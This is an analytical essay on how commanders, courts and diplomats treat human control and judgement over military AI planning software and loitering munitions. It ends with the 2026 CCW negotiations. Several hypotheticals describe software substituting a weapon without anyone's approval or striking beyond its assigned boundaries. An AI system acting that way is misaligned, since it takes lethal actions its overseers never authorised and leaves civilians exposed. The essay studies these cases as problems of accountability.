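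Strict rules for weapons may not contain the effects of AI used elsewhere in a force. The OODA loop is a model of decisions in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that restricting automated decisions at the tactical level will do little to contain the strategic effects of AI, because commanders at all levels are coming to depend on it. As they do, the line between a machine that predicts and a person who judges becomes harder to draw. The article argues for this trend without measuring it, but the argument applies to the concept that Clark and colleagues proposed, whose software would support planning well above the level of a single weapon.

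#### Would crews follow a machine's orders?

Sparrow and Henschke use the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, to describe an arrangement in which a machine decides and people carry out its decisions. The opposite arrangement, in which people direct machines, is the centaur, which has a human upper body on a horse's body. Most rules on autonomous weapons assume a centaur and concern how firmly people must direct the machine. If software assigns the patrol boat and nobody examines the assignment, the sailors are part of a minotaur because they are carrying out a machine's decision.

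Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, and Sparrow surveyed cadets training to become US officers about both arrangements for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). They started from the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI in future wars. Lushenko gave the main finding in a War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*: cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare". Their trust could reach about the level they already place in AI for strategic decisions. Senior officers had learned to support AI they did not trust, because the military leadership regards it as decisive for keeping ahead of an adversary.

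Lushenko gave no sample size or percentages on the podcast, so we know the direction of the finding but little about its strength. The benchmark is also uncertain. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), he writes that it is unclear what shapes service members' trust in AI for strategic decisions. His earlier commentary *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) is more discouraging for anyone planning to build such teams. It found that service members questioned the merits of fighting alongside machines in a hypothetical war with a comparably strong opponent. Their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and the regulations around it.

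Even a precise figure would not establish whether crews *should* follow such orders. On the podcast, Henschke distinguished whether people trust a machine from whether it deserves their trust. Sparrow added that people who grow up with a technology may understand it better, but may equally stop noticing what was wrong with it. If cadets readily accept direction by machines, rules about such direction become more urgent, because crews will be less likely to object. Sparrow also imagined a soldier at a checkpoint in an occupied town who, asked why he is there, replies that a computer told him to be. The townspeople could resent this even if the soldier never fired a shot, and no rule about autonomous weapons would prevent it.

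The conclusion about whole forces would be true if the rule covered planning software and orders to crews. It would also be true, more trivially, of a force that had no crews and whose software only launched weapons. DiNapoli notes an intermediate case in which a targeting program falls under the directive because it is built into an autonomous weapon.

### From an approved plan to approved attacks

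1. The commander approved the plan.
2. The plan contains all the attacks.
3. So the commander approved each attack.

The conclusion is sound if "approved" means that the commander who approves a plan has authorised every attack in it and answers for them. A finance minister who signs a budget authorises every purchase in it in the same way, but without judging each one. The conclusion doesn't follow if "approved" means that somebody judged the individual attack, which is what many advocates of meaningful human control want. Here, too, the confusion seems to be possible rather than observed, although a former US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, used a phrase that could encourage it. In 2022 he said that the pilot of a crewed aircraft would be "calling plays" for the uncrewed aircraft around it. DiNapoli replies that in American football, nobody would say that the coach who calls a play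 is in it.

A rough calculation shows how little looking an approval may involve. Suppose that software gives a commander 12 plans, each with 30 assignments of units to tasks, and that she has ten minutes to read them:

*12 × 30 = 360 assignments*

*600 seconds ÷ 360 ≈ 1.7 seconds per assignment*

In 1.7 seconds she can read a unit's name and task, but she can't check who lives near the target or whether the weapon suits the weather. If she approves the plans, she has not judged each assignment, even if the form she signs states that she has.

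The figure assumes that she gives every assignment equal time, which she need not do. If the 12 plans are alternatives, she could spend ten seconds on a summary of each and choose one, leaving eight minutes for its 30 assignments, or 16 seconds each. If only three of these are attacks and the rest are flights, refuelling and surveillance, she could give each attack two minutes and 40 seconds. That may be enough for a mapped compound that lawyers have already examined. If the 12 plans are instead for 12 different groups of units and must all go ahead, with three attacks in each, she has 36 attacks to consider and less than 17 seconds for each. Six officers sharing the work would have 100 seconds per attack.

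The calculation does not show that her approval is worthless, or that machine-made plans are worse than human ones. Commanders also approve their human staffs' plans in summary form. A general who reads a human plan with 360 assignments in ten minutes has the same 1.7 seconds for each, and few people would conclude that he has lost control of his army. His approval can still establish that the plan serves its purpose, that its risks are acceptable and that it violates no orders from his superiors.

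When a human staff writes the plan behind the summary, somebody has chosen each assignment, and the general can ask that officer why. He may also know which of his planners is careless with maps. When software writes the plan, the commander may be the first person to consider an assignment, in which case her 1.7 seconds are all the human attention it gets. The software's plan may still contain fewer errors, as the best tool's plans did in the Air Force's third experiment. A force can therefore reduce errors in its plans while also reducing the human judgement that goes into them.

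Checking only a sample of assignments gives limited protection against bad ones. If one of a plan's 30 assignments is bad and the commander closely studies three at random, she has a one in ten chance of including the bad one. She would do better to choose assignments near civilians, or those where the software was least certain, provided that the software shows her which they are.

More time for review would not solve everything either. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that in early uses of AI for surveillance and reconnaissance, the options a machine selected could narrow people's view of their choices before any human review began. The commander might study the 12 plans for an hour and never think of a thirteenth that avoids attacking. In a similar example from DiNapoli, an intelligence analyst who has been ordered to list ten priority targets asks an AI platform for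 help. She controls the list to the extent that she controls what she asks for, and she will not notice a target that the platform overlooked.

Requiring a separate approval for every attack would not be enough either. The US Army's C-RAM system detects incoming rockets and mortar rounds and shoots them down with a rapid-fire gun. An operator certifies each target, but DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said that the human "just presses the button" and that the time available approaches the limit of human reactions. Each engagement is approved separately, but the operator exercises little judgement in approving it. This may be tolerable for shooting down mortar rounds, but for attacks on vehicles or buildings it would reproduce the problem of the person who fires whenever a light comes on.

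Annett and Giordano therefore want forces to build the review into the system. They consider passive monitoring insufficient and propose compulsory human checkpoints when an operation crosses defined thresholds, outputs that people can inspect, and logs that they can audit afterwards. In the invented case, a checkpoint would help if it stopped the plan until somebody had looked at the attacks, but it would help less if it only added another button to press. They would also vary the depth of human involvement with the risk, so the commander could let the software arrange refuelling by itself and spend her ten minutes on the attacks.

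Approving a plan amounts to approving each attack in it only if the plan specifies each attack, including its target, place, time and weapon. Somebody with current information must also have judged each attack, as the planners and lawyers did in Ekelhof's example of the F-16 pilot. Neither condition holds for an order to search a box and attack any launcher found there, because the attacks do not yet exist when the commander approves the plan. The attacks carried out must also match those approved. If she approves an attack on a parked launcher at one o'clock and the launcher drives into the fishing town at half past two, the software then carries out an attack she did not approve.

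## What control means in the law of responsibility

If that attack kills people in the town, someone will have to establish who is responsible. The commander did not approve it, but the law can hold commanders responsible for things they never approved. Several of the relevant rules depend on "control", and the staff officer and the diplomat could each find some support in them.

### Control over subordinates

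Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, covers commanders whose forces commit crimes. Lawyers call this command responsibility. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under her "effective command and control" if:

- the crimes resulted from her failure to control the forces properly;
- she knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing the crimes or about to commit them;
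- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation and prosecution.

Control here means a superior's material ability to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed this test in a case about Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia, and the International Criminal Court uses much the same one. The tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who held a senior military post in the area but had no such power over the guards.

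The legal test of control differs from control in military doctrine. Under NATO's definitions, the naval commander keeps operational control of a detachment when her radios fail. If its crew shot shipwrecked sailors during the failure, a court would ask what she could have done. She couldn't have stopped them, but she could have reported them the next morning. The legal test resembles meaningful human control in that both depend on what a person is able to do, whatever her formal authority.

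However, the material ability test concerns control over people. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders*, commanders must prevent violations by members of the armed forces under their command and by "other persons under their control". The power to punish, which is half of the test, makes no sense for a munition.

### When a state answers for an armed group

International courts also use "effective control" to decide when a state is responsible for the acts of an armed group that is not part of its own forces. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered US support for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The court held that financing, training and equipping the contras, and even helping to select their targets, was not enough to make the United States responsible for their violations. The United States would have needed effective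 control of the operations in which the violations took place.

The Yugoslavia tribunal chose a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić. Under this test, a state has "overall control" of an organised armed group if it finances or equips the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its military actions. The state need not direct each operation. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test for state responsibility, but accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international.

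Suppose a neighbouring state arms a militia on the launcher coast and helps to plan its campaign, and the militia then shells a village on its own initiative. The state probably has overall control of the militia, so the fighting may count as an international conflict. It probably lacks effective control of the shelling, so it isn't responsible for it as its own act. The militia's leader may still have effective control of the gunners, in the sense of Article 28, if he could have stopped or punished them.

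The International Court of Justice looks for control over each operation, much as Article 36 wants control over each attack. Despite this similarity, Zamani gives a reason in his Lieber Institute article not to borrow the court's test for autonomous weapons. Courts designed these tests to attribute private conduct to a state, and he thinks they would be a bad fit for individual criminal liability. The naval commander's case doesn't call for either test, because a state is responsible for the conduct of its own armed forces however well or badly anyone controlled them.

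### Miller's proposal

Miller builds his definition of meaningful human control on command responsibility. A commander's legal duties have never depended on her directing every shot, so he thinks a weapon need only let her apply the necessary and reasonable controls to prevent violations. The amount of control required depends on the weapon and where it is used.

His example is a machine that hunts enemy tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. Far from any town, limits on area and time may be enough, perhaps with roadblocks to keep civilians away. Closer to towns, the commander may also need to mark hospitals and other places that the machine must not fire on. If it can't reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles in a street, people will have to supervise it. The commander could also send crewed helicopters to the towns and use the machine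 on the open roads.

According to Miller, the commander also decides before launch whether the weapon should continue or stop attacking if it loses contact, for example because its link is jammed. Her decision depends on whether the mission would be lawful without supervision. If the weapon can't take that instruction, she has to plan as though nobody will supervise it.

The proposal uses duties that armed forces already know, and it requires more control where civilians are at greater risk. But under Article 28 a court considers whether a commander used the power she had, while meaningful human control concerns how much power she must have. A commander whose weapons leave her little chance to intervene has fewer measures "within her power", so she may bear less responsibility. Jean-Pierre Bemba's case shows how limited power can help a defendant. His Congolese militia killed, raped and pillaged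 in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The International Criminal Court convicted him in 2016, but its appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because they found that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties he faced as a remote commander with troops in a foreign country.

Miller avoids this problem by turning the commander's duties into requirements for the weapon's design. If she must prevent violations, engineers must give her a weapon she can understand, limit and investigate. His definition therefore relies on the duty to command responsibly and would work even if no court convicted a commander under Article 28.

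### A machine is not a subordinate

Article 28 presupposes subordinates who can commit crimes. A munition has no intentions, so it cannot commit a crime. If it kills a family by mistake, there may be no crime for which the commander could answer as a superior. Miller passes over this difficulty and treats the weapon as if it were one of the commander's soldiers. He writes that she may be criminally liable if she failed to take the measures necessary to prevent its inappropriate use of force.

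Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur, expected autonomous weapons to blur the distinction between "weapons and warriors". Cook (2019) quotes him in *Taming Killer Robots* to support adding new standards to the law of war. Even if the distinction does blur in people's minds, a court would still need a human defendant.

A commander can be criminally responsible even when no subordinate is guilty. ICRC's *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* distinguishes a commander's direct criminal responsibility from her responsibility for failing to prevent her subordinates' violations. Article 28, as quoted in CJAD's legal database entry *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, allows for both because it applies "in addition to other grounds of criminal responsibility". If she orders an attack on civilians, she is responsible for the order, whether a gunner or a munition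 carries out the attack.

She also has a duty to take precautions. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means that minimise harm to civilians. Cook quotes Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two specialists in the law of war, who apply the same reasoning to proportionality. The people who program an autonomous weapon beforehand, change its criteria by radio or decide to launch it into a particular place "remain fully responsible". An operator violates the proportionality rule if he approves a weapon so imprecise for its surroundings that excessive harm to civilians is reasonably likely.

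This reply answers most of the objection, but it leaves a gap in criminal law. Under Article 28, a court can convict a military commander who should have known about her subordinates' crimes, even if she did not. The Rome Statute generally requires more for crimes she commits herself. She is guilty of launching a disproportionate attack, for example, only if she knew the harm would be clearly excessive. Suppose her gunner deliberately shells a farm near the target to kill the family there. She may be guilty because she should have known what he was about to do. But if she overlooks the farm on her own map and carelessly sends a munition there, she has probably not committed a war crime under the Statute, although she has breached the duty of precautions.

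Her armed force could still discipline her, and some national laws punish carelessness, but national law on commanders varies between countries. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on international criminal law, found that at least 16 of the Statute's then 123 member states had adopted all or many of Article 28's requirements for military commanders. At least 50 others had various provisions for punishing commanders.

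#### The first accident

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof sees another gap. A commander who uses a well-tested weapon for its intended purpose, with every reasonable limit on its use, isn't liable if it does something nobody could have foreseen. Miller replies that this can happen only once for each kind of failure, because after the first accident the commander has a duty to have it investigated and to prevent another. He compares such an accident to a satellite-guided bomb hitting a house because of a guidance error. The first error is a tragedy but probably not a violation, while continuing to use such bombs without an investigation could be a crime.

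The comparison is helpful but incomplete. A stray bomb misses a target that a person chose, while the munition may hit exactly what it selected, in which case the mistake lies in the selection. It is also harder to tell whether two of the munition's accidents count as the same accident. If it attacks a fishing boat's radar in May and a weather station in June, an investigator has to decide whether one fault caused both.

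Miller recognises that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did. He thinks commanders will probably have to restrict such a weapon severely or stop using it, unless engineers can build systems that people can examine afterwards. Some first accidents are also foreseeable. If tests show that one dive in 200 hits the wrong kind of object, a navy that launches 400 munitions should expect about two such mistakes. It won't know where they will happen, but it knows enough to keep the munition away from places where a mistake would kill many people.

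### Duties on people

The United States has long maintained that the law of war binds people, not their weapons. Heather Roff, Moyes's co-author on the 2016 briefing, discusses this view in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. The Pentagon's law of war manual applies the duties of distinction and proportionality to persons, because an inanimate object can't assume legal obligations.

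Few people in the debate now dispute this. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on which the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, had provisionally agreed by that December, also states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Richard Moyes of Article 36 even criticises fellow campaigners who object that autonomous weapons could not apply the rule of proportionality. The rule was never addressed to weapons, so the objection wrongly suggests that people could transfer their duty to a weapon.

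Roff concludes that meaningful human control and the American position are much the same. In her view, control consists of processes and rules that people create and enforce, and it has never required physical control of a weapon after release. She thinks the real difficulty is deciding how much authority people may delegate.

A commander who lets a lieutenant choose the target remains responsible for supervising him, and the lieutenant takes on legal duties of his own. Software can't take on legal duties. If the commander lets it choose the target, she and the others who plan or decide on the attack have the same duties as before, but may know less about the target. The principle that law binds people therefore identifies who must take precautions, but doesn't ensure that they can take them.

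### A responsible chain of human command and control

In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, one of which uses the military phrase "command and control". Principle (d), in the *Final report* of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW (2019), calls for ensuring accountability for developing, deploying and using emerging weapons systems, partly by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The principles were "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and states did not adopt them as a treaty.

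Read literally, principle (d) requires weapons to operate within a human chain of command, but it does not require human control of each weapon. The words "responsible" and "human" describe the chain. The principle does not require a person to choose the target, watch the weapon's flight or be able to stop it. The preceding principle deals separately with human-machine interaction, which "may take various forms". The loitering munition in the opening case would probably satisfy principle (d) even at 3.20, because an operator launched it on the orders of a commander who answers to her own superiors.

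In Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), Moyes similarly takes principle (d) to mean that accountability depends on the human structures in which people use a weapon. An accountability gap would then be a fault in those structures, not a necessary result of the technology. States disagreed in that year's talks about whether autonomy could create such a gap, according to the chair's summary (GGE on LAWS, 2019).

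But Moyes thinks the principle doesn't address a better objection. A commander may be accountable, because she holds the post, without being reasonably responsible for what happened. Suppose the navy authorises her to use a munition that can search for nine hours, and gives her no means of updating its instructions. If it hits a school bus in the eighth hour, the navy can hold her to account, although the important decision was the navy's, to authorise such a long search. Moyes fears that armed forces will gradually accept such arrangements, or spread accountability and responsibility so widely that "neither really fall anywhere at all". He saw signs of this in working papers that Britain and Australia submitted to the CCW.

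The expert group's later draft supports the view that a chain of command is necessary but not sufficient. It lists operation under a responsible chain of command and control as one of several measures for ensuring "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The others include limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time or make it self-destruct. If the chain were enough, states would have had no reason to list the rest. But the draft says that states "must" ensure individual accountability, including through such a chain, and only that they "should" take the listed measures.

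The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a UN transcript, but the dispute over what control requires continued. At the group's last meeting, according to another UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, says that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons systems. Miller also thinks responsible command requires control, so he and the campaign disagree mainly about how much control is needed.

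### Who answers for the software's choice of unit

In the opening case, the commander picked a plan that used the loitering munition. Suppose a farmhouse stands 40 metres from the launcher, outside the fishing town. The software could have sent a drone with a camera and a smaller warhead, which was just as likely to destroy the launcher, but it selected the munition because the munition was closer. The explosion at 3.20 kills a family of five.

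A staff officer would call the choice of unit control, in the sense of regulating forces. It is also a choice of weapon, so the duty of precautions covers it. Miller explains that if several weapons would achieve the same advantage and satisfy proportionality, attackers must use the one that poses the least risk to civilians. The strike may therefore be unlawful even if five deaths were not excessive in relation to the launcher's military value. Since the software has no legal duties, any breach must lie in what people did or failed to do.

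The commander is the first candidate for responsibility because she decided on the attack. If her screen showed the farmhouse and both weapons, and she chose the munition for no good reason, she failed to take a feasible precaution. If it showed only one overall score for each plan, as in the Mosaic wargames, she may not have known about the drone. An investigator would then ask whether she should have looked further, and why her superiors gave her software that hid the difference. Under Miller's account, a superior who passed on an inaccurate assessment of the system may face discipline, but the commander remains liable for limitations she should have recognised.

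The operator probably bears little responsibility if nothing in his orders gave him reason to doubt the attack. A staff officer who deliberately removed farmhouses from the map so that attacks on them would go ahead may have committed a crime. Article 28 could then also apply to the commander, because the staff officer is a human subordinate. The company's programmers are normally outside the commander's chain of command, so she has no material ability to punish them, and any case against them would rest on other law. The state is responsible for an unlawful strike by its armed forces, whatever happens to these individuals.

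The analysis becomes harder if the software changes the plan after she approves it. Suppose she chose the drone, an enemy missile shot it down at three o'clock, and the software sent the munition instead without anyone's approval. Zamani notes that accountability is relatively easy to establish for munitions because a person activates them, but that planning systems can leave a considerable gap between the human decision and its execution. An investigator would have to look at whoever authorised the software to substitute weapons, and at what that person knew about how the weapons differed. If the navy had allowed substitutions years earlier and the commander could not switch them off, she would be in the position Moyes describes, accountable for an attack she had little power to prevent.

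The launcher that drove into the fishing town raises a different issue, because the commander's order prohibited attacks there. If thorough tests had shown that the software kept to its boundaries, she could reasonably rely on it, and its first failure would resemble the guidance error in Miller's bomb. If it had crossed boundaries in exercises and she knew this, she should not have used it so close to a town.

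If the software had assigned a crewed aircraft and its pilot had then deliberately attacked civilians, Article 28 would apply as usual. The software's role in choosing the pilot would not excuse the commander. But if command relationships changed with the radio links, as in the Mosaic design, the pilot might have been under her command for only 20 minutes. A court would have to establish whether she could have stopped him during that time or reported him afterwards.

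Each of these answers depends on records of what the software proposed, what it left out and what people saw. The expert group's draft requires states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations. For machine-assigned attacks, investigators would need access to the assignments the software rejected, since a log of only the chosen plan would not show that the drone had been available.

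## The choice between control, judgement and command in policy texts

An investigator can learn from logs what people saw and did, but whether that was enough depends on the rule. Governments have argued for years about which word the rule should use. The United States would rather avoid "control". In a passage that Zamani quotes in his Lieber Institute article, it objects that focusing on the word would "obscure rather than clarify" the real problems.

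### Judgment over the use of force

The American delegation explained in a 2018 working paper for the expert group that an operator may control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgement, for instance if he reflexively presses a button whenever the weapon recommends a strike. It wanted to ask instead whether machines help commanders and operators carry out their intentions.

Horowitz and Scharre used a similar example, a person who fires whenever a light comes on, to show why human control has to be *meaningful*. The example of this operator is therefore a good argument against asking for "control" alone, but a weak one against the campaigners' full phrase, "meaningful human control", which already excludes him.

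American policy prefers the word "judgment" and applies it to the design of weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Nobody has to approve each target, because judgement over "the use of force" can mean a decision to send a weapon into an area. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an article published in Breaking Defense in May, still treated the directive as the current rule but wrongly described it as requiring human involvement in every lethal engagement by an AI system.

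The commander who attacked the radars could satisfy this rule even though nobody judged the third radar, because she weighed the risk to people in the box and limited the munition's targets, area and flight time. The rule would probably exclude a munition that its maker had sealed so that users could not set any of these limits. She could then judge only whether to launch it, and launching it near a town would rarely be appropriate.

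The rule doesn't clearly exclude the operator in the American delegation's own example. If he has a full minute and good pictures but approves every strike out of habit, the weapon's design still complies because it allows him to exercise judgement. He would instead violate the directive's separate requirement that people who authorise or operate such weapons take appropriate care.

"Appropriate" is about as flexible as "meaningful". The United States defends this flexibility, arguing that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

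Judgement can also exist without control. If a commander carefully sets limits for a munition and a software fault then carries it past them, she has exercised judgement, but the weapon is out of control. A rule that mentions only judgement would have to cover this failure under another heading, such as testing.

### Australia's system of control

Australia kept the word "control" in a 2019 paper for the expert group, but used it much as armed forces do. The paper described a "system of control" that begins long before an operation. As Devitt summarises it, the system starts with law, policy and design, and continues with testing, legal review, certification and training. The government and the military then give strategic guidance, choose the weapons and set the parameters of their operation. The government must approve deployment. The last stage is the decision to use the weapon, which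 includes targeting permissions, operating parameters and rules of engagement. The armed forces must also keep an auditable record of decisions.

Suppose lawyers have reviewed the loitering munition, the navy has trained its operator, and the rules of engagement allow attacks on launchers. The dive at 3.20 then happens within the system of control, even though nobody had looked at that launcher. Now suppose a lieutenant buys a camera drone from a shop, tapes a grenade to it and flies it by hand into a launcher she has watched for ten minutes. She controls this attack as closely as anyone could. It falls outside the system because no lawyer reviewed the weapon and nobody certified her to use it, yet many diplomats would worry more about the first attack.

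The Australian approach makes it harder to overlook faults in design and training, which an operator can't correct during an attack. Its weakness is that every stage can deal with classes of weapons and targets, so a force can complete all the stages without anyone examining the object it hits. Devitt also considers when commanders "step in", and wants them to take part while engineers are still designing the weapon and its screens. A commander who first encounters a weapon at the last stage has to work with limits and displays that other people chose.

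### From "context-appropriate" to "control and human judgment"

The expert group tried to combine control and judgement. An earlier chair's summary, reported in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, still relied on military vocabulary. It called for applying humanitarian law through a "chain of responsible command and control by human operators and commander" and required states to ensure that an operator or commander exercised judgement over the operational context.

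By November 2024 the group's draft prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Later drafts put judgement first, and that order became the group's standard wording.

The adjective raised the question of what each context requires. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put two possible readings to delegations. Either people must always exercise judgement and control while the weapon selects and engages its target, or they may sometimes do so indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target.

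On the first reading, the dive at 3.20 is unacceptable, but it would be acceptable if the operator had watched through a camera and confirmed the launcher. On the second reading, the commander's limits on the munition might be enough over an empty stretch of coast at night, but would not be enough over the fishing harbour at noon. The chair also asked which features of the context should determine how much human involvement an attack needs, and when. Without an answer, two states could agree on the phrase but disagree about almost every attack.

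He later moved the phrase from the draft's part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The phrase could originally pass for a summary of duties that states already had, but the move made it look more like a separate duty, which might apply even to an otherwise lawful attack. A Reuters report of March 2026, carried by ThePrint, described it as a measure to ensure that these weapons comply with humanitarian law. That description fits either interpretation, which probably helped the phrase stay in the draft.

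The draft of July 2026 attached four measures to the requirement. In a working paper that August, the ICRC (2026) singled them out as practical operational guidance. It also highlighted separate provisions that would prohibit weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, and require the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

### The consensus text of September 2026

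On 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised draft. He left the paragraphs on the human role for an informal session that evening because many delegations saw them as a single package, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

The phrase changed again during these last negotiations. According to a UN transcript, Greece said that it preferred the original wording but could support "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey used the same phrase in its statement on the final day. The transcripts are unofficial and were produced by speech recognition, but both contain this phrase. Neither delegation mentioned "context-appropriate", so the group seems to have dropped it.

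The new word order could matter because "human" describes both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only the second in "control and human judgment". The control might then come from software that keeps a munition within its assigned area. Greece accepted the phrase because another part of the text rules this out. A government that later quotes the phrase alone would lose that protection.

Campaigners had already noticed the larger change. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Dropping "meaningful" need not weaken the requirement if the measures that accompany it are specific. But campaigners relied on the word to establish that pressing a button without thinking does not count as control, and that exclusion now depends on the phrase "human judgment".

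#### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded how the group had understood its working description of these weapons. The description depends on what a system "is capable of", and the group rejected proposals to refer to a weapon's purpose or primary function. A loitering munition therefore falls under the description even when an operator confirms every target. Article 36's test for banning weapons also depended on what a machine could do, but the consequences here are milder because falling under the description only brings a weapon within the scope of the text.

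The chair also explained that "specific group of targets", which seems to mark an exception, means targets that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If the naval commander sends munitions against six launchers that a drone has found parked in a quarry, the exception would probably apply. It would not apply if she sends them to attack any launchers along the coast, because she has chosen only a class of target and the machines identify which objects belong to it. This is close to the difference between the compound that the F-16 pilot bombed and the third radar.

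#### What the text asks of people

When presenting the report to a preparatory meeting, the chair said that it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and that it specifies how people exercise them. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report also contains measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people be able to understand the weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances.

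An earlier version had required states to ensure that people do understand this. The chair changed it on 3 September because understanding is difficult to ensure. His reason is sensible, since no government can guarantee what an operator understands, but the change weakens the rule. A navy could comply by writing a clear manual, even if the commander never read it. Stop Killer Robots had told the group in March that users' functional understanding of a system is a key component of meaningful human control.

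The chair also deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, covered the manufacture of weapons among other things. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. Austria regretted the deletion and later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

States interpreted the remaining text in different ways. Turkey, which had denied that the references to control and judgement created a new standard, also stated that one of the measures does not rule out autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, within limits a human has already authorised. On this reading, a patrol boat could shoot down an incoming missile automatically if someone had authorised that response before the boat left port. Russia called human control important for complying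 with humanitarian law, but wanted each state to decide its specific forms and methods. Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control and warned against having many national interpretations.

So the group only partly answered the chair's 2025 question. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that all 128 states in the convention could accept a text that requires control and human judgement. If Turkey or Russia used the munition in the opening case, they could still maintain that it complied.

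#### "Control" in French and Russian

States negotiate in several official languages, and the usual words for "control" differ in meaning between them. The ordinary French term for meaningful human control is *contrôle humain significatif*. *Contrôle* traditionally means checking, as in *contrôle des billets* (ticket inspection). French speakers also use it to mean having power over something, but *maîtrise* expresses that idea more clearly.

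The difference is sharper in Russian. *Kontrol'* usually means checking or supervising, while *upravlenie* means directing or steering, and is the word Russian officers use for the command and control of troops. In its ordinary sense, *kontrol'* might suggest watching a process and correcting it when something goes wrong. That would describe an operator who can veto the munition's choice of target more naturally than a commander who draws the box and then loses the radio link, because the commander has directed the weapon but cannot check on it.

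In both languages, the word for "control" therefore leans towards the sense of checking, more strongly in Russian than in French. But ordinary usage is weak evidence of what a delegation meant, because diplomats know the English term and its history. Russia's wish to leave the forms of control to states is better evidence of its position than the dictionary meaning. If the instrument becomes a treaty with several authentic versions, the law of treaties will presume that its terms have the same meaning in all of them, and lawyers would have to reconcile any difference.

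### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group recommended that the convention's members endorse its text at their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In a joint statement published on 12 November, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots went further, calling for a mandate to negotiate, within one year, a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

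The conference instead gave the expert group another two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Anews reports that in 2028 the group is to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The mandate is stronger than the previous one, which let the group formulate only "elements" of an instrument, but it doesn't commit anyone to a treaty.

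Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews, and pointed out that a month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty during the conference. The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and either could have blocked such a mandate under the convention's consensus rule.

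The choice of words will matter more if the instrument becomes binding. In a political declaration, states can leave "control" vague and explain their practice afterwards. Under a protocol, one government could accuse another of breaking the rule, and both would have to say what control they think it requires. States that want a treaty may therefore face pressure to accept looser wording to get one.

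### Command authorised in advance

While diplomats moved towards judgement, some researchers have proposed replacing control with command. Devitt's proposal is for weapons that people can't usefully supervise during operation. Some, such as software that counters a cyberattack, act too fast. Others, such as an uncrewed vessel on a long voyage, act so slowly that their operators' attention wanders. A swarm may do too many things at once. Devitt would have people make the decisions beforehand, when they have time to think.

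She models the idea on advance care directives, in which patients state which medical treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander would first spend many hours in simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing down a fast system or speeding up a slow one until people could follow and judge its behaviour. The commander would then sign an "advance control directive" describing, among other things, the weapon and the conditions in which it works, the missions and actions the commander authorises, her goals and the risks she accepts, and who is responsible for what. The machine would record its actions and report them once it regained contact.

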